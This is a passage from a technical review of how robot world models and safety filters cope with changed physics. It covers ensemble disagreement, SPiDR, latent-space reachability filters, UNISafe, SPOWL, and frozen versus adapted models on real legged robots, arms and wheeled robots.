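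On the 507 moves that the gate should have blocked, about 12% of the 4,096 test cases, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4%. The model nearly always predicted that the agent would pass through. Its calculated accuracy on the other cases was more than 99%, so almost all of its remaining errors were missed gates.

The context improved the model's predictions on average but removed nearly all of its ability to predict the one event that works like a barrier. The 256 records probably included evidence of the gate, since random movement should have produced a fair number of blocked moves. But most records showed ordinary movement, which may have led the model to infer that nothing was in the way. Here a missed gate only wastes a step, and the planner still reached its goal more often with context than without (30.7% against 13.0%). A delivery robot that made the same error about a glass door would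 collide with it.

### Familiar rules in new combinations

A model that has learned each rule separately may still fail on combinations of them. Even with 256 records, the MechanismGrid model was wrong on about three in ten predictions for unfamiliar pairs. The model with memory on Push-T showed a similar weakness when several changes occurred together.

More training on single rules did not solve the problem. Yan and colleagues trained MechanismGrid models with 14 different amounts of computation. With plenty of context, the error on training data fell overall as computation increased, but the error on unfamiliar pairs fell at first and then rose. They call this compositional overfitting. The benefit of context for reaching goals peaked at 45.9 percentage points and was down to 26.6 at the largest amount of computation. The share of correctly predicted cells stayed close to its peak, so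 checking only that figure would have missed the decline.

The planner wasn't the main cause of this decline. When the researchers gave it the true distances to the goal and a reliable way to turn predictions into positions, it reached more goals, but success still fell at the largest amounts of computation.

The results were better in KeyDoor, a grid in which the agent needs a key to open a door. There the model trained on single rules and some combinations of them. On four unseen combinations, context raised its accuracy from 23.2% to 94.4%. Training on some combinations may have taught it how rules combine, although KeyDoor has fewer rules and its model also trained with extra information about positions and keys.

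Training on every combination of rules soon becomes impractical. Nine rules can form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, and twenty can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A real robot may face a worn tyre, a heavy load and a wet floor at once, even if its simulator only varied them one at a time.

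## Planning cautiously and filtering unsafe actions on robots

An agent may face conditions that its training didn't cover and that it can't infer from recent experience. It could still avoid harm by acting cautiously when its predictions are unreliable, if it can tell when they are. For example, ANYmal's planner avoids paths with a high predicted risk of failure. But a learned network also produces that risk estimate, so the estimate may be wrong in the same unfamiliar places as the predicted paths.

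### Estimating uncertainty from disagreement

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is partly random or because the model has too little data. Wang and colleagues call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, the standard terms. On loose gravel, a robot's foot slides a different distance at each step, and no amount of data would let a model predict every slide exactly. A model trained only on concrete also can't predict how far a foot typically slides on gravel, but data from gravel would fix that.

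Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty due to lack of data with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. The networks end up making similar predictions where recordings are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same data, but their predictions tend to spread out where there are few recordings to constrain them.

Suppose five networks predict how far a push will move a block. For a familiar push, they predict 1.00, 1.01, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.00 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.006. For a push harder than any in the data, they predict 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.71. A planner can calculate this spread before the robot moves, but it can measure the prediction error only afterwards.

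### Penalties and worst cases

A cautious planner can subtract the disagreement from the predicted return. Write R̄(a) for the average return that the ensemble predicts for plan a, and σ(a) for the standard deviation of those predictions. The planner chooses the plan with the highest value of

R̄(a) − λσ(a)

where λ sets how much the planner avoids uncertainty. The alternative is to judge each plan by its worst outcome over a set P of possible dynamics, and choose the plan that maximises

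min over p in P of R_p(a)

where R_p(a) is the return of plan a if the environment follows dynamics p.

Suppose a robot can reach its charger by a short route down a ramp or by a long route around it. Four of the five models predict that the ramp is safe, and the fifth predicts that the robot will slip and fall:

| Route | Predicted returns | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9, 9, 9, 9, −1 | 7 | 4 |
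| Long | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

A planner that uses only the average takes the ramp. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers the short route's score to 7 − 4 = 3, so the planner takes the long route, as it would for any λ above 0.5. The worst-case planner compares −1 with 5 and also takes the long route. If the ramp is dry, taking the long route loses 4 points on every trip. The long route has the higher average return only if the chance of slipping is above 40%, but someone who cares about the fall itself may prefer it at a much lower chance.

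*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) lists several methods that act on disagreement. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, and MOReL ends the predicted run in a heavily penalized state once it reaches situations the model hasn't learned. Plan2Explore does the opposite and steers towards uncertain situations to collect new data.

### When all the models are wrong together

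Now suppose the simulator contained no slippery ramps. All five models learned from it, so they all predict a return of 9 for the short route. Their disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero for every λ, and the worst-case return is also 9. Both cautious planners therefore send the robot down the ramp. Disagreement can show where simulated data is lacking, but models trained in the same simulator can agree even where it differs from reality.

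Khan and Šiljak measured this with DINO-WM on Push-T. They trained three predictors on top of its frozen image encoder and changed the simulator partway through a run. The predictors saw the last three real images and predicted one step ahead. To express errors in physical units, Khan and Šiljak trained a separate network to read the block's position from the latent state. The table shows how each quantity changed compared with an identical run without the alteration, so 1 means no change:

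| Alteration | Error in physical units | Observed latent error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction added between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of the block, at that step | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became nearly three times worse, but the disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. The largest rise in disagreement, to 1.13, came from a change of lighting that did not affect the physics. A robot that relied on disagreement to set its speed would therefore slow down when only the lighting changed and speed up on a slippery floor, where its predictions are less accurate.

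The shove was unpredictable, so the disagreement of 1.00 in that row is not surprising. Two steps later, when the predictors' input included the displaced block, disagreement had dropped to 0.74.

A further experiment suggests that a more varied ensemble wouldn't be enough to fix this. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of how the block was moving. On the slippery floor, this changed the one-step latent error by less than 3%, both for their predictors and for the published DINO-WM model. The predictors were barely using the block's motion, which was the only evidence that the floor was slippery. In training, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so its earlier motion gave almost no information beyond what the current image and the next action already provided. If no network in the ensemble uses the block's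 motion, different starting weights won't make the networks disagree about it.

They suggest using models that take objects' responses to actions as input, like the agents that infer physics from recent experience, but they did not test this. Their ensemble was small and trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, so the alarm rates could change with better predictors. The experiment also covers only one task in one simulator.

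Disagreement was useful under the original physics, where its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56 one step ahead. The correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 of a longer predicted run, which is a problem because planners need the estimate over the whole plan. A planner that predicts a plan from a single image also has no evidence that the friction has changed, so it calculates the same penalty as it would have on the old floor.

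### SPiDR: disagreement between simulators

Disagreement becomes more informative if engineers make the simulators differ on purpose. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the variation between randomized simulators as a safety margin. It trains an ordinary policy in hand-built simulators instead of planning with a learned model, and the robot then runs that policy without retraining.

The task has a reward and a separate safety cost, such as 1 for every step in which the robot touches an obstacle. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest return whose expected total cost stays within a limit d. Ordinary domain randomization applies this limit to the average cost across the simulators, so a policy can meet the limit in training and exceed it in reality, even when every simulator is nearly right. Suppose one action leads to a rewarding but unsafe state 60% of the time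 in every simulator, and another does so 50% of the time. If the limit is 60%, the trained policy takes the first action. If the real chances are 10 points higher for both, that action exceeds the limit at 70%, while the second would have met it at 60%.

The theory starts from a bound much like the simulation lemma, but for cost:

C_real ≤ C_sim + γL/(1 − γ) × D

C_sim is the average cost in the simulators. D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy reaches in simulation. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state. If the whole right-hand side is at most d, the real cost is also at most d.

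Nobody can calculate D without data from the robot, so SPiDR replaces it with something the simulators can provide. At each training step, the program takes the current state and action and runs them through n simulators with different physical parameters. It calculates the variance of each component of the next state and adds the variances to get v. Training then uses the cost

c + λv

in place of c, and leaves the budget unchanged. Any penalty uses up part of the budget, so the policy has less left for actual violations.

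Suppose a toy car's state consists only of its position, and λ is 45, a value that worked on the real race car described below. After a hard burst of throttle, four simulators predict positions of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 metres. The variance is 0.01, so the penalty is 0.45, nearly half the cost assigned to a collision. After a gentle burst, they predict 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.54 metres, and the penalty is 0.018. The policy can still accelerate hard, but not often.

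### What SPiDR's guarantee assumes

The main theorem guarantees that the policy's average cost in reality stays within the budget if the penalty is everywhere at least as large as the scaled distance between reality and the worst simulator in the family. It also assumes that some policy can meet the penalized budget, and that small changes in state cause only limited changes in expected cost. A single run may still exceed the budget.

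A second theorem shows that, with high probability, the distance is at most a multiple of v plus two kinds of extra terms. Some shrink as the number of simulators grows, but another depends on how far reality lies from the randomized simulators as a whole. For example, if every simulator leaves out the play in a worn joint, the variance v doesn't measure that error directly, so λ has to be large enough to cover it. If all the simulators give the same next state, v is zero and no choice of λ helps, so the proof assumes a minimum spread.

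An ensemble of simulators therefore still has the weakness of learned ensembles, but to a lesser degree. Simulators with different friction produce different predictions by construction, whereas the predictions of networks trained on a single friction value need not differ.

### SPiDR on two robots

The first robot was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The second was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that followed commands for speed and turning. The safety measure for the Go1 was the number of steps in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can strike each other. Each method produced five policies from separate training runs, and each policy had five real trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

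SPiDR kept the average cost within the budget on both robots. Domain randomization alone met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both real robots. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the more aggressive policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of performance in the move to reality. SPiDR completed every Go1 trial without falling, while RAMU, a baseline that trains for robustness in a single simulator, followed the commands in about 12% of its trials and fell in the rest. RAMU used its default settings and no domain randomization, so a tuned version combined with domain randomization might perform differently.

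Two simpler remedies didn't work. Training with a smaller budget reduced the cost measured on the real car, but even a budget of zero left it above the limit. A smaller budget applies the same caution everywhere, including in states where the simulators agree, and the training algorithm struggled to meet a budget of zero. In simulation, widening the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make ordinary randomization safe either.

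SPiDR met the budget in all six simulated tasks with altered physics, while domain randomization failed in every one. In one task, a version of the race car was trained with a simple motion formula and tested with tire forces and detailed motor behaviour, and only SPiDR met the budget. This is encouraging because the randomized parameters did not include those added effects. Eight simulators were enough to calculate the penalty in the three tasks where the number was varied, and using up to 32 made training only slightly longer.

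The choice of λ complicates the claim of zero-shot safety. The recommended procedure starts on the real robot with a large λ and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the budget. Each policy learns only in simulation, but real trials help decide which policy to keep. As and colleagues point out that the first deployment is already safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that the later trials are for recovering performance. Choosing that initial value still requires knowing roughly how wrong the simulator is. The trials are also too few to reveal rare accidents.

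A planner with a learned model could use the same penalty. Its designers would train the model on many simulators, with the physical parameters as an input, and the planner would compare the model's predictions for each candidate plan under different parameters. The guarantee would hold only if the penalty also covered the learned model's errors relative to the simulators.

### Learning which situations are doomed

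Some dangers are hard to express as a cost function. For example, a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but few engineers could write a formula for a spill or a simulator for a soft bag. The gridworld shields needed a description of the dangers and of each action's possible outcomes. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn both from recordings.

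People first label the images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table. A classifier then learns a margin ℓ(z) for each latent state z, which is negative if the failure has already happened. By then it's too late to act, so the filter also needs to recognise states from which failure is unavoidable. It learns a value V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

where z′ is the latent state that the learned model predicts after action a. V is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it always takes the safest action from now on. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

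Suppose a cart is 2.5 metres from a ledge and can reduce its speed by 1 metre per step before each move. If it is moving at 2 metres per step, it moves 1 metre and then stops, 1.5 metres from the edge, so V is 1.5. If it is moving at 3 metres per step, it moves 2 metres, then 1, and ends half a metre past the edge, so V is −0.5, even though the margin is 2.5 metres in both cases. In a simulated task with toppling blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

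The agent learns V and a backup policy by reinforcement learning inside the frozen learned model, without causing more real spills. During use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the predicted value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action; otherwise, the backup policy takes over. The filter works with any task policy, including a human operator. The method has no formal guarantee because it uses learned approximations throughout instead of the exact solution.

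### Skittles and M&M's

Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter on 1,300 recordings of a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations with spills. They then tested it on the arm with two policies trained by imitation. The weaker policy lifted the bag from its closed end and spilled in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those it spilled only one sweet. The stronger policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

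These recordings came from the same real robot, so the results don't show transfer from simulation. But the team also tested the frozen filter on new bags by replaying a motion known to cause a spill. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one, the backup policy took over before the spill but couldn't stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the pretrained encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the dynamics model still predicted the behaviour of a Skittles bag.

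Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. In a simulated driving task, the model was trained on recordings without right turns. The filter then classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

### When the filter is wrong about safety

A more dangerous error occurs when the model predicts a safe outcome for a situation absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car whose training data never included driving into a forbidden area. When the model predicted the result of driving in, the car in its prediction jumped to a safe position outside the area, so the filter rated the drive as safe. Checking whether the predicted latent state resembled the training data also worked poorly, because the model had predicted a familiar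 state for an unfamiliar situation.

Their remedy, UNISafe, treats any prediction with too much uncertainty as a failure. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and each member also predicts how random the outcome is, which lets the program separate disagreement from randomness. If u is the remaining uncertainty and ε the largest value allowed, the margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The filter then learns V as before, so it steers away from states that lead unavoidably either to a failure or to predictions it can't rely on.

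The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction, a way of setting limits from held-out data. Suppose the designers have 99 held-out recordings and accept false alarms on 5% of familiar runs. They score each recording by a high percentile of its uncertainty values and use the 95th-lowest score as ε. A new run from the same source will score at or below ε at least 95% of the time. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar dangers the filter misses.

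In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results of 1,000 trials per method, in percent:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54 | 18 | 28 |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the earlier filter and completed slightly more tasks, but it overrode the task policy about five times as often. The simpler measure, which doesn't separate disagreement from randomness, prevented a few more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

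Seo and colleagues had a real Franka arm playing Jenga replay 50 motions that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the earlier filter. The model had again learned from recordings of the same robot, this time 720.

These tests involve unfamiliar actions and positions, where ensembles tend to disagree, but they don't include a change in physics like Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. Seo and colleagues also assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation, which an engineer can't guarantee outside the simulator.

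To respond to changed physics, a safety filter probably has to use observed prediction errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. Recent errors determine a set of plausible states around the current prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value, V, in that set. If V is 0.3 at the predicted state but −0.1 at another state in the set, the backup policy takes over. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, where observed errors doubled, the set would presumably grow. But the filter can react only after the first bad prediction, so it wouldn't help with a danger that arrives in a single step.

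No method of handling uncertainty helps if the encoder discards the information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, in which case the filter makes the same decision for both. For example, if an open bag and a sealed one have the same latent state, the filter must either let the arm lift both and spill the open one, or stop it from lifting either.

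### Learning reward and safety together

A filter corrects a policy that was trained separately. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) instead train one agent, SPOWL, for both reward and safety. Its learned model predicts rewards, safety costs and the long-term value of each. The agent also learns a cautious policy as a fallback.

At each step, SPOWL plans three steps ahead. It looks for plans whose predicted return is no lower, and whose predicted cost is no higher, than the average for the policy's own plans. The agent takes the planned action only if its estimated long-term return is no lower, and its estimated long-term cost no higher, than those of the policy's action. Otherwise it takes the policy's action.

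The table compares SPOWL with TD-MPC2, which ignores safety, and SafeDreamer, an earlier safe agent with a learned model. Each cell gives the return and then the cost per episode:

| Simulated task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 26.9, 1.5 | 27.5, 52.3 | 12.0, 10.3 |
| Same, harder version | 13.7, 4.8 | 27.4, 179.0 | 5.2, 0 |
| Car, reach a goal | 31.3, 1.0 | 34.8, 51.2 | 6.6, 0 |
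| Point robot, press buttons | 10.0, 5.4 | 33.4, 103.3 | 0.1, 0.3 |

In the easier tasks, SPOWL avoided nearly all the violations and lost little reward. In the harder ones, it earned half or less of TD-MPC2's return. SafeDreamer often had no violations, but partly because it achieved very little.

SPOWL was trained and run in the same simulated environments, so these results provide little evidence about transfer. It compares the plan with the policy to protect against unreliable plans, but it uses the same learned cost estimates to evaluate both. If a slippery floor makes those estimates too low for every action, the agent may choose the better of two unsafe actions. SPiDR explicitly accounts for simulator error, but only through its penalty during training. A latent filter can override an action just before the robot executes it, provided the filter's predictions are still accurate enough.

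### The price of caution

Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with one that estimates the probability of failure and blocks actions above a chosen risk. With a risk threshold of 0.1, 28% of 50 runs on the task with toppling blocks ended in failure and 4% were unfinished. Halving the threshold to 0.05 reduced failures only to 22% and left 70% of runs unfinished. With their own filter, 20% of runs ended in failure and none were unfinished, so a more cautious robot isn't always safer than one that recognises danger more accurately.

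UNISafe is sensitive to its threshold too. In a simulated driving test, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones at the calibrated threshold. When the threshold was raised by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states. Lowering it by 0.3 from the calibrated value increased the share of unsafe states recognised only slightly, from 95% to 96%, and reduced the share of safe states recognised to 85%.

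Penalizing disagreement can also teach a robot to avoid walking. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a learned model of an ANYmal robot, used with a training method that applies such a penalty. When models disagreed more and the penalty weight stayed the same, the policies trained on them learned to end the episode instead of walking. Every model that the audit fine-tuned predicted better than the original model both one and eight steps ahead, yet most produced worse policies. The audit doesn't establish the cause, but higher disagreement may have made the penalty for walking too large for the policies to learn to walk.

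The worst-case planner has the same problem if its designers include too many possibilities. Suppose they add a sixth set of dynamics to the charger example, in which both routes are slippery. The short route would then return −1 and the long one −2. Staying put returns 0 under all six, so the planner never leaves, even though the long route is safe under five of them. If the designers instead remove every set of dynamics with a slippery floor, the planner takes the ramp. Its decision depends on which dynamics the designers consider possible, and they can't determine which ones to include from simulator data alone.

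One way to be cautious is to limit the damage that a mistake can do. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, start a robot arm at low motor torque after its move from simulation. They assume that the possible damage grows in proportion to the torque limit T, and require pT ≤ D, where p is the rate of safety violations and D is the damage they accept. If nothing is known about p, they assume it is 1, so when D is 2, T can be at most 2. If trials then show violations in 10% of cases, T can rise to 20, less a margin for the effect of raising it.

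Their robot also kept updating its policy, but a robot that no longer learns could follow the same rule for its torque limit. The limit would slow the robot down and might leave it unable to lift heavy objects. It would also create a new difference from training, because a model that learned at full torque would overestimate how far the weakened arm moves.

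## Changed physics on real robots, with the model frozen or adapted

To measure what an agent loses by not retraining, researchers can run it twice on the same robot, first with its original weights and then after it has learned from some data collected on the robot. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) did this with a four-legged robot on slippery and soft ground. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm pushed a box after the team changed the box's balance or the surface under it. In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a small wheeled robot drove around a track.

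| Robot and change | Trials per model | Frozen | Adapted | New real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, Teflon slope | 15 | 0 successes | 14 successes | 35.7 minutes |
| Four-legged, foam | 15 | 5 successes | 15 successes | 32.1 minutes |
| Arm, hidden weight in the box | 30 | 0 successes | 27 successes | 24 frames |
| Arm, cloth under half the track | 30 | 1 success | 30 successes | 24 frames |
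| Wheeled, ordinary track | 20 | Laps, far from the lane centre | Laps, close to the centre | 17 minutes |
| Wheeled, commands reversed | 20 | No laps | Laps | 17 minutes |

Suliga et al. and Lanier et al. keep the world model's original weights fixed and train a small extra network to correct its predictions. Both papers therefore call the world model frozen. But the extra network learns from data collected in the changed environment, so the agent as a whole has adapted.

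### A four-legged robot on Teflon

Levy and colleagues tested a Unitree Go2 on a slope and on foam, with five trials at each of three walking speeds on each surface. On the slope, the robot had to walk 1.82 metres over two Teflon-covered panels, tilted by 3.0 and 5.7 degrees, with plastic wrapped around its feet to reduce grip further. On the foam, it had to cross 3 metres of overlapping pads, each 5 centimetres thick. The simulator didn't model soft ground.

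The agent learned everything in simulation. An expert policy first learned to walk using the simulator's internal state. The team then recorded about 100 million steps in which the expert, or an earlier and worse version of it, controlled the robot, and a program sometimes disturbed the actions at random. From these recordings, a world model learned to encode observations, predict the next 25 latent states, and estimate the rewards and the long-term value. The planner on the real robot is the same type as ANYmal's (MPPI), and it scores a plan by

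r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ²⁴r₂₄ + γ²⁵v

where the r terms are the predicted rewards and v is the estimated value at the end of the plan. It plans 50 times a second, so each plan covers half a second.

With the frozen model, the robot never crossed the slope and covered 0.68 metres on average. Levy and colleagues converted the model's predictions into foot positions and found that it predicted the front left foot would hold, but the foot slipped. After fine-tuning, the model predicted the slip, and its average latent error on a held-out walk fell from 0.076 to 0.019. The planner then chose different movements.

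Two things might have helped the frozen model. It was trained in a simulator where the friction coefficient varied between 0.2 and 1.2, and it takes as input the last half-second of the robot's movements, from which it could in principle infer that the feet are slipping. Levy and colleagues don't give the coefficient for Teflon under plastic feet, but it may well be below 0.2. If so, the robot had to infer a value outside its training range. The drones and the pushing agents with memory inferred such values less reliably than values within their range.

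Planning with the wrong model may have made the robot walk worse on the slope. A simple policy that imitated the expert, also trained without real data, crossed it in 3 of 15 trials. At the two lower speeds, this policy covered about 1.5 metres on average, while the planner covered 0.7 and 0.4. At the highest speed, the planner got further (0.9 metres against 0.6), and on the foam the two did about equally well. The low-speed results fit model exploitation, because a planner whose model assumes firm ground will favour movements that need it. However, the imitation policy is a separate network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

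On the slope, the new data came to about 107,000 steps, roughly a thousandth of the simulated data. Levy and colleagues gave the same amount to two reinforcement learning methods that update a policy directly, IQL and RLPD, but neither got the robot across the slope in 15 trials. On the foam, IQL succeeded in 6 trials, and RLPD made the robot so unstable that the team didn't evaluate it.

### Which part of the model was wrong

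*Simulation Distillation* fine-tunes only the network that predicts the next latent states. The encoder, the reward and value estimates, and the policy that proposes actions to the planner keep their weights from simulation. The fine-tuned robot's success therefore shows that these parts were good enough for the real slope, and that most of the loss in performance came from the dynamics predictions.

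A plausible reason is that a value estimate is useful to a planner if it ranks better states above worse ones, even when its numbers are wrong. A peg close to its hole is better than a peg on the floor, both in simulation and in reality. The dynamics model, by contrast, has to predict what a particular motor command will do, which depends directly on friction, weight and stiffness.

Levy and colleagues checked the value estimates with a UR5e robot arm inserting a peg into a hole. During a successful attempt, the estimated value rose steadily. They report that in a failed attempt it dropped sharply when the arm let go of the peg. They also tried updating more of the model on this task. Updating the encoder made the arm lose all ability to do the task, because the reward and value networks no longer received the kind of latent states they had learned to evaluate. Updating the value network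 also severely reduced performance.

The arm also had to screw a leg into a table. It used three cameras, and the team updated its dynamics model after every 20 attempts. They tested each version in 20 trials and published the success rates as curves, without numerical values. Over about 100 attempts, the updated model's successes per minute rose to 1.5–2 times the frozen model's. So the frozen model was already completing some of these tasks, unlike on the slope.

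A control experiment in simulation shows that the original training data matters. With the full model, trained on the mixture of good and bad behaviour, the planner inserted the peg in 90% of trials with varied physics. With a model trained on the same amount of data from the expert alone, it succeeded in 10%. A planner tries many actions an expert would never take, and the expert-only data didn't show their consequences.

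Levy and colleagues note that keeping the value network frozen can also limit how far the robot improves, because at some point the network no longer distinguishes good real attempts from slightly better ones.

### A hidden weight and a piece of cloth

Suliga and colleagues had a Franka Panda arm push a box with its closed gripper. A run succeeded if at least half of the box crossed a marker and the box had turned no more than about 25 degrees. The planner used the cross-entropy method with a one-step horizon and compared the predicted latent state with a picture of the goal.

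Under ordinary conditions, the frozen model succeeded in 26 of 30 runs on the real robot. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one physical change with the same task, goal and planner, not the effect of a whole move from simulation to reality. In one test, a weight hidden from the cameras inside the box shifted the box's centre of mass to the right. In the other, a visible cloth under half of the track made the friction uneven.

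Both changes make a box turn when the gripper pushes it in the middle. The planner made a new plan at every step but still failed. Suppose each push turns the box by 4 degrees and the model predicts no turning. The next image shows the box at its new angle, but the model again predicts that a push in the middle will move it straight. After seven pushes, the box has turned 28 degrees and the run has failed.

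The model predicts the next latent state from the current images, the gripper's position and the action. Its input doesn't include earlier pushes, so it can't infer the box's weight from how the box has turned.

The remedy adds small correction networks at 96 points inside the predictor and another at its output. Together they have 29.2 million parameters, 4.5% as many as the predictor. After each of three runs, the program trains these networks to reduce the difference between the predicted and observed latent states. This training requires no rewards or measurements of the weight or friction.

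| Method, on the real arm | Hidden weight (% of runs) | Cloth (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 3.3 |
| Update the predictor's own weights | 20 | 100 |
| LoRA, a standard method of light fine-tuning | 30 | 66.7 |
| Corrections inside and at the output | 90 | 100 |

When the weight was hidden, retraining on the same few frames could thus recover between a fifth and nearly all of the runs, depending on the method. Chance may also matter, since results varied when the team repeated the adaptation three times in a simulated version of the hidden-weight task. Success averaged 56.7%, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points.

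In the same simulated task, adding the weight also cut the success rate of an imitation policy without a world model from 96% to 0%, so the failure isn't specific to planning with a learned model.

### Lower prediction error without better control

To find out what the corrections had learned, Suliga and colleagues trained a second set in simulation, by the same procedure, on a box without the hidden weight. On held-out runs, the second set accounted for 95.3% of the error reduction in the side camera's latent states and 71.7% in the wrist camera's. Most of what the first set had corrected was therefore a general mismatch unrelated to the weight.

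With the weight in the box, however, the second set of corrections succeeded in only 6% of 50 runs and the first set in 72%, even though their prediction errors were nearly equal.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A planner compares three pushes by their predicted distance from the goal and picks the lowest:

| Push | True distance | Frozen model | General correction | Correction for the weight |
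|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Centre | 4 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Right of centre | 2 | 14 | 4 | 2 |

The frozen model's average error is 10. The general correction subtracts 10 from every prediction and reduces the average error to 1.3, but the planner still picks the centre. Its choice changes only in the last column. The part of the error that differs between actions may be small, so an update that minimizes the total error can remove most of the error without correcting that part.

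Suliga and colleagues couldn't identify what the corrections encode, so it is unknown whether this happened in the experiment. They do show that the corrections are narrow. Corrections learned in simulation solved none of the real tasks, and those learned on the real arm solved at most 10% of the simulated ones. Changes of colour and background did much less harm, with success between 54% and 84%.

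Adapting to the weight also made the robot worse at the original task. In simulation with an ordinary box, the adapted model succeeded in 54% of runs and the frozen model in 85.3%. If someone removes the weight, the adapted robot faces a new distribution shift and would need a way to detect when to switch its corrections off.

### A wheeled robot with its commands reversed

Lanier and colleagues studied the Duckiebot, a low-cost wheeled robot that follows a lane using a forward camera and its own measured speed. The simulator contained a 3D reconstruction of the real track and its surroundings, but it reproduced the driving physics only roughly. The robot made 6 decisions a second in simulation and 10 in reality.

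The DRAW agent, like Dreamer, follows a trained policy and doesn't plan while driving. In the adapted version, ReDRAW, a small network learns a correction to the model from real data, and the policy then trains again inside the corrected model. The comparison is therefore between a frozen policy and a retrained one.

The latent state consists of variables that each take one of several values, and the model gives each value a score, which it converts to a probability. Suppose one variable records which way the robot turned. After the command "turn left", the model scores left at 2 and right at 0, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. If someone has reversed the robot's commands, the real robot turns right instead. Adding −2 to the score for left and +2 to the score for right swaps the probabilities to 12% and 88%, and the rest of the model can stay unchanged.

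On the ordinary track, the frozen DRAW agent completed laps but strayed far from the centre of the lane. A frozen DreamerV3 agent drove off the track in every attempt. Lanier and colleagues suspect the cause was DreamerV3's recurrent network. The real robot moves differently from the simulated one, so the network received unfamiliar sequences of observations. DRAW's policy uses only the current observation, so it can't have this problem.

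The agents that benefited from memory in earlier tests had trained on many versions of the physics. In the Duckiebot simulator, the team varied the camera's position and angle but relied on real data to correct the physics, so Dreamer had little chance to learn to use its memory to recognize a robot that moves differently.

Neither frozen agent completed a lap when the commands were reversed. Fresh observations couldn't help, as in the earlier example of the motor connected backwards. ReDRAW completed laps after learning from 10,000 steps of human driving. Ordinary fine-tuning of DreamerV3 on the same data failed on both versions of the track, possibly because it overfitted.

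Overfitting was easier to study in simulation. Lanier and colleagues changed four simulated control tasks by adding wind or an external torque, or by reversing the actions. The frozen agents did badly on all four. Fine-tuned agents sometimes improved at first, but all eventually got worse as training continued on the same 40,000 steps. ReDRAW kept its performance over 3 million updates. This matters on real hardware because nobody can test the robot after every round of training to find out when to stop.

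With 10,000 steps instead of 40,000, ReDRAW sometimes overfitted. Lanier and colleagues also suspect that such a simple correction can only capture simple changes in the physics. A reversed command is a large change but a very regular one. ReDRAW's data came from a trained expert in simulation or a human driver, both already able to do the task under the new conditions, whereas Levy's robot collected its own data while it was still failing.

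### Robots that worked without new data

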